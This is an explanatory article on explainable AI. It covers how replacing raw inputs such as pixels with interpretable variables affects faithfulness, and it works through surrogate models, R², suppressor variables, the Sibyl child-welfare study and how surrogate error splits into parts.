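# Replacing pixels with understandable variables, and what it costs in faithfulness

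## Variables, linear models and faithfulness: the basic terms

Interpretability research tries to describe, in terms a person can follow, how a machine-learning model gets from its input to its output. The obvious variables to use in such a description are the model's own inputs. This works reasonably well for a model that predicts medical bills from age, weight and smoking, but badly for one that classifies photographs, because its inputs are the brightnesses of single pixels and people don't think about photographs one pixel at a time.

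Researchers therefore replace the pixels with something else, such as regions of the image or named properties like "curved beak", and use these to explain the model. Either the new description no longer quite matches the model, or researchers have to rebuild the model around the replacements, which may make it less accurate. Measuring these losses requires a few technical terms. The most basic is *variable* (often called *feature*), which means a single number that goes into a model or an explanation.

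### What an image classifier takes in

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. A classifier takes in the grid as one long list of these numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, the list has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries, each of which is a variable. The classifier outputs a score for each possible label, such as cat, dog or ship, and chooses the label with the highest score.

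A single pixel carries almost no meaning. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course, point out that all the pixels change when the camera moves, even though the cat being photographed is the same. They also show three altered copies of one portrait, one with parts covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are equally far from the original when compared pixel by pixel, but a person would notice the covered parts at once and hardly notice the shift.

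### Linear models and neural networks

A *linear model* multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. Suppose one predicts a person's yearly medical bill in dollars from three variables:

$$\text{bill} = -2{,}000 + 250 \times \text{age} + 100 \times \text{body mass index} + 20{,}000 \times \text{smoker}$$

where "smoker" is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else. A 40-year-old non-smoker with a body mass index of 30 gets −2,000 + 10,000 + 3,000 = 11,000 dollars, and the same person as a smoker gets 31,000. Anyone can read the weights. Ten more years of age add 2,500 dollars, whatever the other two variables are.

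The arithmetic is the same for pixels. Li and colleagues give the example of a toy image with four pixels, whose brightnesses are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score, calculated from another row of weights, is 437.9, so the toy classifier labels the image a dog. A reader can check every step but learns nothing about cats from the weight of −0.5 on the second pixel. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *The Need for Interpretable Features*: "ML models are only as interpretable as their features."

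A *neural network* stacks many such sums. Its first layer computes many weighted sums of the input and passes each one through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on until the last layer produces the scores. Without the non-linear step, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single linear model, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With it, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of all the others, so no single weight can describe that effect.

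The numbers that a network computes between input and output are its *activations*. One early network with 150,528 inputs computed 253,440 activations in its first layer and still had 4,096 in the last layer before the scores. Activations come without names, so replacing pixels with them does not by itself make the variables more understandable.

### Describing a model in other variables

The *underlying model* is the model that someone wants to explain, usually a neural network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, separated the variables this model computes with from the variables used in the explanation. They called the second set an *interpretable representation*, which describes the same input in variables that people can understand. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers standing for words, while its explanation uses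 one variable per word, 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. For images, they used one variable per *superpixel*, a connected region of similar pixels. If an algorithm divides a photograph into 40 superpixels, the photograph is represented by a list of 40 ones, and changing an entry to 0 means hiding that region.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, describe an interpretable representation as an interface between the data a computer stores and the ideas a person thinks with. They extend the present-or-absent coding to tables, where a variable can record whether someone's age falls in the same range as the age of the person whose prediction is being explained. They also stress that the representation determines which question an explanation can answer. Many explanation methods use a default representation.

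New variables still have to be connected to the model's output, usually with a *surrogate*, a simple model, often linear, that imitates the underlying one. To build it, a researcher runs the underlying model on many inputs and fits the surrogate to its outputs, not to the true labels. A surrogate may cover all inputs or only those near a particular input, in which case it is called a *local* surrogate.

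### Faithfulness

*Faithfulness*, or *fidelity*, is how closely an explanation or a surrogate matches what the underlying model does. For surrogates with numerical outputs the common yardstick is R², the share of the variation in the underlying model's output that the surrogate reproduces. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, writes it, for an underlying model $f$ and a surrogate $g$, as

$$R^2(f,g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-g(x))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

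The numerator is the average squared gap between the two models' outputs, and the denominator is the variance of the underlying model's output. If the model outputs 10, 20, 30 and 40 on four inputs and the surrogate outputs 12, 18, 32 and 38, every squared gap is 4, the variance is 125, and R² is 1 − 4/125, or about 0.97. A perfect copy scores 1, a surrogate that always outputs the model's average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) applies the same measure to local surrogates. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists alternatives such as how often the two models give the same label.

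A faithfulness score applies only to the set of inputs it was measured on. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small network on two-dimensional data and picked 50 points where it gave each class a probability of about one half. Around each point, Burger scattered thousands of random inputs and fitted a surrogate to the network's outputs there. The score works much like R², with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for doing no better than a constant guess. It averaged 0.742 over all the scattered inputs, but 0.258 over those within a distance of 0.3 from the point, where the explanation was supposed to hold. Fewer than one in twenty of the scattered inputs fall that close, so they have little effect on the overall score.

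R² is also limited because it compares only outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the available data, so a surrogate that uses race could reproduce the predictions quite well and still misstate how the model arrives at them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) instead defines faithfulness by the model's "true reasoning process". That is harder to measure, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have to rely on proxies, whose results can differ from task to task.

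Intervention is one of the more demanding proxies. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) require an explanation to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone alters a variable in a way that the model's training covered. Rudin's imaginary surrogate fails this test because changing the entry for race, while keeping age and record the same, changes the surrogate's prediction but not the model's.

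### Accuracy and understandability

*Accuracy* is how often a model's outputs match the true labels. It differs from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the model, and either can be high while the other is very low.

For example, a classifier might output "gull" whenever a photograph has water in the background. Of ten test photographs, seven show water (four gulls and three ducks) and three don't (a gull on a roof and two pigeons), so the classifier gets six right. A surrogate with a single variable, "water present", agrees with the classifier on all ten. It is therefore perfectly faithful on this set, even though it mislabels the same four birds. A different rule, "red spot on a yellow beak", might label all ten birds correctly, but it would match the classifier on only six. Anyone deciding whether to trust the classifier needs the water rule, because it describes how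 the classifier behaves.

Eshbaugh measured this separation on real insurance data. A neural network reached an R² of 0.87 against the true medical costs (the same formula, with true values in place of $f$), and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78. A linear surrogate of the network reached 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the true costs, lower than the ordinary linear model. The surrogate's error against the true costs combines the network's error with the surrogate's deviation from the network, and on this dataset the two compounded. This is one small dataset, and Eshbaugh gives no spread over repeated runs for it. On California house prices, however, a surrogate came closer to the true prices than the network it approximated in districts with higher incomes than any in the training data.

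In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) describe an explanation as an approximation of a model, which is itself an approximation of the world. They argue that even if both approximations were perfect, they would not show that the world works the way the model does, because a model can predict outcomes correctly through a different process from the one that produces them.

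*Understandability* is whether the intended reader can make sense of the explanation. NIST (2021), the US standards agency, separates this from correctness in its principles for explainable AI, asking both that users understand an explanation and that it correctly reflect the system's process. An explanation can easily be understandable without being correct. In an example from *Four Principles of Explainable AI* (2020), a system correctly labels an object a car and explains that it is the right size and has four wheels. The explanation is clear and sensible but false, because the system had actually matched the object to a car in its training set.

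### Two routes away from raw inputs

One of the two ways to use understandable variables is to keep the underlying model and describe it in those variables after training, which is called *post-hoc* explanation. The model still makes the predictions, so its accuracy does not change, but the explanation may be unfaithful to it. Rudin argues that some unfaithfulness is unavoidable, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. How much unfaithfulness is tolerable depends on the use. Rudin objects that when an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the reader cannot tell in which 10% of cases it is wrong.

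The other approach is to build the model on the new variables from the start, so that its prediction is, for example, a weighted sum of a few named scores. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) uses the common name for this approach, *inherent interpretability*. The weights are part of the model itself, so they describe its final step exactly. The risk is instead lower accuracy, because the model can't use any information in the pixels that the new variables leave out.

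Researchers have long disputed whether that loss is real. Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth, and reports that the algorithms differed by at most 1% on data about New York's electrical grid. But Rudin's case is strongest for data that already come with meaningful variables, which images lack. For vision, Rudin makes the weaker claim that *some* forms of interpretability cause no such loss. Madsen and colleagues compared language models with and without a layer of named topics across a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small penalty that did not grow with scale.

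Four kinds of substitute for raw inputs recur on these routes:

- Image regions turn a picture into a short list of patches, each present or hidden, as in LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues.
- Example images supply variables that measure how similar the input is to a stored picture or piece of a picture, known as a *prototype*.
- Named *concepts* are properties that a person can name and recognise, such as "curved beak", and a *concept bottleneck model* scores them first and then predicts the label from those scores alone.
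- Learned features come out of the network's activations by an automatic procedure, typically a *sparse autoencoder*, which rebuilds the activations from a few active features out of a large learned set, and people look for names afterwards.

The variables' names need checking on either route. Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a quantity that the model computes with, paired with a description that a person reads. Only the quantity enters the calculation, so a score labelled "curved beak" adds the same amount to the weighted sum even if it responds to the colour of the sky.

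## Why a linear model is only as understandable as its variables

The weights in the model of medical bills are easy to understand only because the reader knows what age and smoking are. Researchers often call linear models interpretable without stating this condition. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questioned this habit and identified the assumptions behind it.

### What reading a weight presupposes

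Lipton separates several properties that people group under "transparency". A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation makes sense on its own. A weight expresses how strongly a variable goes with the label, so it tells readers nothing if they don't know what the variable is. Decomposability therefore requires "that inputs themselves be individually interpretable". *Engineered* variables are ones that a developer or a program has computed from the original data to help the model predict. A model with anonymous or heavily engineered variables is not decomposable, even if its arithmetic is simple.

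A linear model with very many variables is no longer simulatable. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about 42 hours to compute one label's score for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. Linear models also stop being decomposable when their variables are heavily engineered. Lipton concludes that linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

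Lipton adds that neural networks usually take raw or lightly processed inputs, while a linear model often needs heavily engineered ones to match their performance. Someone who picks the linear model for its readable weights may end up with weights on variables they can't understand. Lipton's example comes from hospital records, where doctors understand raw variables such as blood pressure. Raw inputs don't have this advantage in photographs, where they are pixels.

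*Interpretability in Data-Centric ML*, an MIT course page, gives a small example of the same point using the California Housing Dataset, in which each row describes a block of houses and the model predicts the median house price. It compares a model trained on the dataset's own variables with one trained on automatically engineered variables. Both reach an R² of about 0.85 against the true prices, but the engineered variables make the explanation much harder to follow.

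The course page also shows a decision tree, which predicts through a series of yes/no questions. Its variables come from principal component analysis, which replaces the original variables with a smaller set of weighted mixtures of them. A reader can follow every branch, but each question is whether a mixture exceeds a threshold, and people don't usually think about houses in those terms.

MIT agrees with Rudin in doubting that using understandable variables reduces accuracy. When data are limited, restricting a model to these variables can exclude others that match the target only by accident. For images, classifiers built on named concepts are a better test of this than house prices.

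### The same variable with opposite weights

Even a variable that everyone understands can have a misleading weight. Lipton points out that vaccination may have a positive or a negative association with flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes variables for old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Invented figures for 1,000 people show how this happens:

| Flu cases | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
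|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 3 of 150 (2%) | 24 of 600 (4%) |
| 65 and over | 20 of 200 (10%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Everyone | 23 of 350 (6.6%) | 30 of 650 (4.6%) |

In both age groups the vaccinated have a risk two percentage points lower. But older people are more likely to catch flu and also more likely to get vaccinated, so the vaccinated as a whole have the higher risk. A linear model with vaccination as its only variable comes out as

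$$\text{risk in \%} = 4.6 + 2.0 \times \text{vaccinated}$$

and a model that also includes age comes out as

$$\text{risk in \%} = 4 - 2 \times \text{vaccinated} + 8 \times \text{65 or over}$$

Neither model is wrong. The first gives the best estimate when a person's age is unknown, and the second when it is known. A reader who sees only the first might conclude that the vaccine causes flu. To interpret the weight on vaccination, the reader has to know which other variables the model includes and which it leaves out.

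### Suppressor variables

Vaccination is related to flu, but a linear model can also put a large weight on a variable that has no statistical relation to the target, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) show in *Explainable AI needs formalization*.

One of their examples is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Suppose that healthy blood pressure is 100 plus half a unit per year of age, that the disease adds 20 units, and that it is equally common at every age. A pressure of 140 is then normal for an 80-year-old and a sign of disease in a 40-year-old. The best linear score is

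$$\text{score} = \text{pressure} - 0.5 \times \text{age} - 100$$

which is 0 for every healthy person and 20 for every sick one. Age has a negative weight, and a reader might take this to mean that growing older protects against the disease. In fact the model uses age to subtract the part of the blood pressure that has nothing to do with the disease. Statisticians call such a variable a *suppressor*: it carries no information about the target by itself, but it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable.

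In real data the cancellation is rarely perfect. Haufe and colleagues therefore use a slightly more general case, their Example A, in which the target $y$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability and the model receives two variables:

$$x_1 = y + h_1, \qquad x_2 = h_2$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are random noise with mean zero, variances $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, and correlation $c = 0.8$. Only $x_1$ contains the target, so guessing $y$ from $x_2$ alone is no better than chance.

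To find the best linear model, give $x_1$ a weight of 1 and call the weight on $x_2$ $k$. The weighted sum is

$$x_1 + k x_2 = y + (h_1 + k h_2)$$

The choice of $k$ affects only the noise in the brackets, so the best $k$ is the one that makes the variance of this noise smallest:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_1 + k h_2) = s_1^2 + 2k\,c\,s_1 s_2 + k^2 s_2^2 = 0.8 + 1.012\,k + 0.5\,k^2$$

The minimum lies at

$$k = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2} = -\frac{0.8 \times 0.894}{0.707} \approx -1.01$$

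The uninformative variable thus gets a weight about as large as the informative one's, with the opposite sign. Using it with $k = -1.01$ reduces the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.288 and raises the share of correct answers from about 87% to about 97%.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the same ratio from the general formula for the optimal classifier. In one of its examples, with variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative variable. Looking only at the variables with the largest weights therefore doesn't rule out suppressors.

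### A faithful weight that readers misinterpret

The weight of −1.01 is a faithful description of the model. If $x_2$ rises by one and $x_1$ stays the same, the output falls by 1.01. But it is a mistake to treat the weight as evidence of how $x_2$ relates to the target.

Other explanation methods have the same problem. Wilming and colleagues worked out the results a range of them would give for Example A. LIME gives $x_2$ a non-zero importance, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the variables. Tests that remove a variable and measure how much worse the predictions get also give $x_2$ importance, because the model predicts worse without it.

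Accuracy drops by ten percentage points without $x_2$, so the variable is important to the model, and a developer deciding which data to collect should keep it. A doctor looking for signs of a disease, however, should ignore it. Wilming and colleagues tentatively count a variable as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They also note that real suppressors are seldom completely unrelated to the target, and that when there is some relation, the correct importance is unclear.

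The distinction matters most for sensitive variables. Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting a link between sex and job performance in its training data, or it may be subtracting the effect of sex from another variable so that its output no longer depends on sex. An auditor would judge these two models very differently but couldn't tell them apart from the weight alone.

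The blood pressure model works in the second way. A real year of ageing raises a healthy person's pressure by half a unit, and the model subtracts half a unit for age, so the score stays the same. The score changes only if someone artificially edits the age and leaves the pressure as it was.

A partial remedy is the *Pattern* method, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the variable and the model's output. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) In Example A, the covariance between $x_2$ and the output is

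$$c\,s_1 s_2 + k\,s_2^2 = 0.506 - 1.012 \times 0.5 = 0$$

while the covariance for $x_1$ is positive. The suppressor disappears from the explanation, as it should if the question is which variables carry information about the target. But the result no longer describes how the model calculates its output, and computing it takes the training data as well as the model. The other methods to which Wilming and colleagues give a clean result on this example also use the correlations in the data. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data came about.

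### What this means for pixel weights

Photographs contain many possible suppressors, and Haufe and colleagues list lighting, weather and objects that block the view. For example, a linear classifier might recognise white cats partly by a bright patch in the middle of the picture. The patch's brightness also depends on the light in the room. A pixel on the wall behind the cat registers the light but not the cat, so the classifier can do better by subtracting that pixel's value. A map of the weights would then highlight the wall, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the classifier confuses cats with walls.

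The toy image classifier with four pixels had a weight of −0.5 on its second pixel. This could mean that cats tend to be dark at that spot or that the pixel helps correct for the lighting, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, study this with artificial images whose correct explanation is known. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows a simple shape, such as a T or an L, against a noisy background. Only the shape's pixels carry information about the label. In one version, the noise at each pixel is independent. In another, the researchers smooth the noise so that neighbouring pixels share it, which turns some background pixels into suppressors.

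PatternLocal first fits a local linear surrogate, as LIME does, and then applies a version of the covariance correction to it. It consistently outperformed the other explanation methods tested and highlighted fewer irrelevant pixels. However, it needs representative training data and a simplified description that is the same for all images. The second requirement is restrictive because superpixels normally differ from one photograph to the next.

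Replacing pixels with more understandable variables does not remove suppressors. Age is easy to understand, and it was a suppressor in the blood pressure model. A region that shows a wall, or a concept score for "bright daylight", could also be a suppressor in an image classifier. But suppressors are easier to recognize when the variables are understandable. A doctor who sees a negative weight on age can at least suspect that it corrects for normal ageing and check, which nobody could do for a single pixel.

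### What confused the users of a real linear model

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows how people cope with a linear model whose variables have names. The researchers spent a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The county was introducing a lasso model, a linear model whose training sets many weights to zero. Its developers had trained it on 461 variables, including the ages of the child and the parents, past reports and past court cases. The model estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years, and presents this as a score from 1 to 20.

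The researchers showed the screeners how much each variable had contributed to a score. Looking back on the project in 2022, Zytek and colleagues report that most of the confusion and distrust came from the variables, not from the model or the type of explanation. The model was linear, and people had chosen its variables by hand and described them in ordinary English, so by the usual standards the explanations should have been easy to follow.

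Some variables were confusingly worded, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". The screeners understood others, such as those about food aid for the family, but saw no connection with the risk to the child. One expert noticed that missing birth dates for both parents lowered the risk score considerably, "which I can't imagine is protective". The variable might have been correcting for another of the hundreds of variables, or it might have reflected a quirk in how the county kept its records. The screener couldn't tell from the explanation.

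The number of variables was also a burden. A team spends five to ten minutes on a case, and reading 461 contributions at one per second would take nearly eight minutes. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment with 100 participants in which longer explanations and repeated variables made people slower and less satisfied. LIME limits the number of variables it shows partly for this reason.

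The evidence from Colorado is mostly comments and interviews. The formal user study had 13 experts, and nobody measured what share of the mistakes each cause produced. Still, the evidence shows that a linear form and plain English are not enough to make a model understandable.

### Properties that a variable may need

Zytek and colleagues also searched 19 leading conferences and journals for machine-learning papers since 2015 that mention "interpretable features" or an equivalent phrase, and found 106. Only 30 of these defined the term, even briefly, and only one measured how interpretable its variables were by asking users. Seven of the definitions amounted to saying that humans had chosen the variables or would have chosen similar ones, and the variables in the child-welfare model meet that standard.

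Their alternative is a list of separate properties, four of which matter most here:

- A variable is *readable* if users can tell what it refers to. A code such as "x12" is not readable.
- It is *understandable* if it refers to a real-world quantity that users can reason about. Age usually qualifies, but the logarithm of humidity may not.
- It is *meaningful* if users have reason to believe that it is related to the target. The parents' missing birth dates failed here.
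- It is an *abstract concept* if it combines several measurements into one idea that users already have, such as a student's "participation" in an online course.

A further property, *predictive*, means that the variable does in fact correlate with the target, whatever users believe. Zytek and colleagues illustrate the list with an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed:

| Variable | Readable | Understandable | Meaningful | Abstract | Predictive |
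|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horsepower | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Horsepower, normalised | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Colour | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Quality (computed from other variables) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| x12 (an engineered variable) | no | no | no | no | yes |

A training procedure that looks only for predictive variables has no reason to prefer horsepower to x12.

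Which properties are necessary depends on the user. Developers want to see the variables exactly as the model receives them, because they are looking for faults in the model. People who use the predictions to make decisions usually care more about the case in front of them. Their needs differ by field, and a more abstract variable isn't always better. Teachers of online courses found summaries such as "participation" useful, but security analysts looking for hacked computers found the original network logs more useful than variables computed from them, because they had to investigate the specific addresses that a suspicious machine had contacted. Surgical teams often found a patient's full pulse recording more useful than the average pulse. MIT also warns that an abstract concept, such as a single score for "neighbourhood quality", is easy to understand but can hide what went into it, sometimes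 on purpose.

### Undoing the encodings

Some variables are hard to read only because developers have re-encoded them for the model. *Standardising* a variable means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts all variables on a similar scale. *One-hot encoding* turns a category into several yes/no variables, because a linear model can't multiply a word by a weight. Zytek and colleagues give examples from a dataset about patches of forest in Colorado. Standardising turns an elevation of 3,179 metres into 0.784, and one-hot encoding turns the name of one of four wilderness areas into four variables, one TRUE and three FALSE.

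An explanation can reverse such steps without changing the model or losing information. The standard deviation of elevation in these data is about 280 metres, so a weight of 1.4 on the standardised variable equals a weight of 0.005 per metre. The contributions of the four yes/no variables add up to a single contribution from "wilderness area".

Zytek and colleagues also recommend conversions that go further. Elevations of 3,179 and 3,123 metres both become "Subalpine", and three measurements of sunlight on the hillside become a light level of "High". These labels are easier to understand, but the explanation starts to lose faithfulness because the model may treat the two elevations differently even though they share a label.

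*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents software that does both kinds of conversion automatically, and returns to the California housing data to show the effect. Before conversion, the explanation of one prediction lists a median income of 1.23, a value of 1.00 for "ocean_prox_nearbay" and the coordinates 37.73 and −122.41. Afterwards it lists an income of $34,231, a location near the bay and the town of San Bruno. The paper's own text mistakes the longitude for the latitude, which supports its case for converting coordinates into place names. In its user studies, participants found the converted explanations more useful than those of existing systems.

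### Choosing variables that people understand

Conversion can't help when the model relies on something that its users have never heard of. In that case developers can choose different variables before training, if they know which ones people understand. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire for this purpose with 1,440 participants. It asks people how far they agree with statements about what a variable means and why it might help to predict the outcome. These two topics correspond roughly to "understandable" and "meaningful" in the list above. The scores hold only for the group that answered, since doctors and patients will rate a blood test differently. They also measure how well people think they understand a variable, and nobody tested whether they actually do.

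A year later, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, used the scores to choose a model's variables. They used two datasets, one about customers who leave a telephone company and one about telling smokers from non-smokers by medical measurements. On each, they trained two random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. One forest used the five most informative variables, and the other used the five most understandable from a shortlist of eight or nine informative ones. In the smoking data, choosing the more understandable variables replaced a liver enzyme and serum creatinine with age and weight.

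Using understandable variables instead of the most informative ones hardly changed accuracy. Averaged over the two possible labels, accuracy for the telephone customers was 75.3% with the understandable variables and 75.4% with the most informative ones. For the smokers, it was 75.5% and 75.4%. Random forests trained on all 24 medical variables averaged 83.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers tuned only the smaller models, but it suggests that limiting the explanation to five variables lowered accuracy by several points, while choosing understandable ones made almost no difference.

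The explanations improved only modestly. When 60 participants compared two explanations of the same prediction and chose the one they understood better, the estimated probability of choosing the version with understandable variables was 64.5% for the telephone data and 71.6% for the medical data. Another 59 participants rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The average differences were 1.03 and 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Rossberg and colleagues point out that the rating scale had not been validated and that the two sets of variables overlapped, which would make any difference harder to detect. Both groups reported only their impressions, so it is unclear whether the more understandable variables helped anyone predict what the model would do.

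## How changing the variables loses faithfulness

Variables that are easy to understand can still describe a particular model poorly. They may leave out something the model responds to, or the surrogate built on them may be too simple to express how the model combines them. Ribeiro and colleagues warned of both problems when they introduced LIME. The two problems have different remedies, so it helps to know how much of a surrogate's error comes from each.

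### Splitting the error

Let $f(x)$ be the underlying model's output on an input $x$, let $z$ be the new variables computed from $x$, and let $g(z)$ be the surrogate's output. Many different inputs can have the same $z$. Write $m(z)$ for the average of $f$ over all the inputs that share it. The gap between model and surrogate is then

$$f(x) - g(z) = [f(x) - m(z)] + [m(z) - g(z)]$$

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term. Among inputs with the same $z$, the second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero, so the cross term averages to zero as well. What remains is

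$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-g(z))^2\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid z)\right]}_{\text{lost variation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(m(z)-g(z))^2\right]}_{\text{misfit}}$$

The lost variation is how much the model's output varies among inputs with the same values of the new variables, $z$. It doesn't contain $g$, so only different variables can reduce it, however complex the surrogate. The misfit is the distance between the surrogate and the best possible prediction of $f$ from $z$, and a richer surrogate can reduce it to zero. The highest R² a surrogate can reach with these variables is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the lost variation to the variance of $f$.

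*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term *residual risk* for the smallest error that any explanation of a chosen kind can achieve. For linear surrogates, this is the lost variation plus the misfit that remains with the best weights. If it is high, even the best linear surrogate in those variables fits poorly, so the researcher has to change the variables or the type of surrogate.

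### Variables that leave out the reason

Ribeiro and colleagues note that the presence or absence of image regions cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Suppose the model outputs 0.9 for sepia photographs and 0.1 for all others, and half of the photographs are sepia. A researcher describes each photograph only by the objects in it, such as a dog or a tree, and sepia is equally common whatever the objects are.

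The average output is 0.5 and every output is 0.4 away from it, so the variance is 0.16. Half of the photographs that show a dog and a tree are also sepia, so their average is again 0.5 and their variance 0.16. The same holds for every other combination of objects. The lost variation is therefore the full 0.16, and no surrogate that uses only the object variables can do better than an R² of 0. Adding the variable "sepia" would let a linear surrogate reach an R² of 1.

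If the objects are correlated with the tone, the surrogate scores better but becomes more misleading. Suppose half of the photographs show a horse-drawn carriage, and 80% of these are sepia, compared with 20% of the rest. The average output is 0.74 with a carriage and 0.26 without, so the best surrogate is

$$g = 0.26 + 0.48 \times \text{carriage}$$

Its R² is 0.36. But pasting a sepia carriage into a sepia photograph wouldn't change the detector's output at all.

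### Surrogates that are too simple

Suppose a cyclist detector outputs 1 if a photograph shows both a person and a bicycle, and 0 otherwise. If $z_1$ is 1 when a person is present and $z_2$ is 1 when a bicycle is present, and both are 0 otherwise, the detector computes $f = z_1 \times z_2$. These variables completely determine the output, so the lost variation is zero.

If the four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875. The covariance of each variable with the output is 0.125 and the variance of each variable is 0.25, so the best linear surrogate gives each a weight of 0.125/0.25 = 0.5. The constant that makes the averages match is −0.25:

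| Person | Bicycle | Detector | Linear surrogate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Every squared gap is 0.0625, so R² is 1 − 0.0625/0.1875 = 2/3. The missing third is entirely due to misfit. A third variable for "both present" would remove it, but adding such variables quickly makes a surrogate hard to read, since an image with 40 superpixels has 780 possible pairs.

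A surrogate that fits poorly can also put weight on variables that the model doesn't use. Rudin suspects that this happened with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and, like the imaginary re-arrest model, may not use race. If the risk falls with age along a curve, a linear surrogate can't match it exactly, and putting weight on a variable correlated with age, such as race, can reduce the error.

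### What masking hides

So far the calculation has assumed a large collection of real photographs. Researchers who explain a single prediction usually start from one photograph instead, mask different combinations of its regions, and run the classifier on the results. Each combination produces exactly one image, so no two images share the same $z$ and the lost variation is zero by construction.

Suppose the photograph is sepia and shows a dog beside a tree. Masking the dog leaves the rest of the picture sepia, so the retro detector still outputs about 0.9. Masking the tree hardly changes the output either. The best surrogate is

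$$g = 0.9 + 0 \times \text{dog} + 0 \times \text{tree}$$

and its squared error is close to zero. The weights are correct, since neither object matters to the detector. But the reason for the high output is the sepia tone, and the surrogate has absorbed it into the constant, where a reader can't see it. Someone would have to recolour the photograph to discover it, and masking regions never does that.

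If the outputs vary only between 0.89 and 0.91, the constant surrogate has an R² of 0, even though it is never off by more than 0.01. It would seem useless if judged only by R², and nearly perfect if judged only by squared error.

In tabular data, many original values can correspond to one value of $z$. If a variable records only that someone is between 30 and 40, the software has to pick an age in that range before it can run the model. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) points out that such ambiguous conversions add unnecessary randomness and make the explanation less faithful.

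Masking an image also requires choosing a colour to paint over the hidden regions, because most image classifiers can't accept missing pixels. In an example from *LIMEtree* (2020), a classifier gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77% when the hidden regions were filled with their average colour, but its prediction changed drastically when they were filled with black. An explanation based on masking therefore describes how the classifier responds to the chosen colour as well as to the loss of the region.

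### Common measures

When only the label matters, researchers often replace R² with the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model agree. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes this as treating the model as an oracle, whose labels count as correct.

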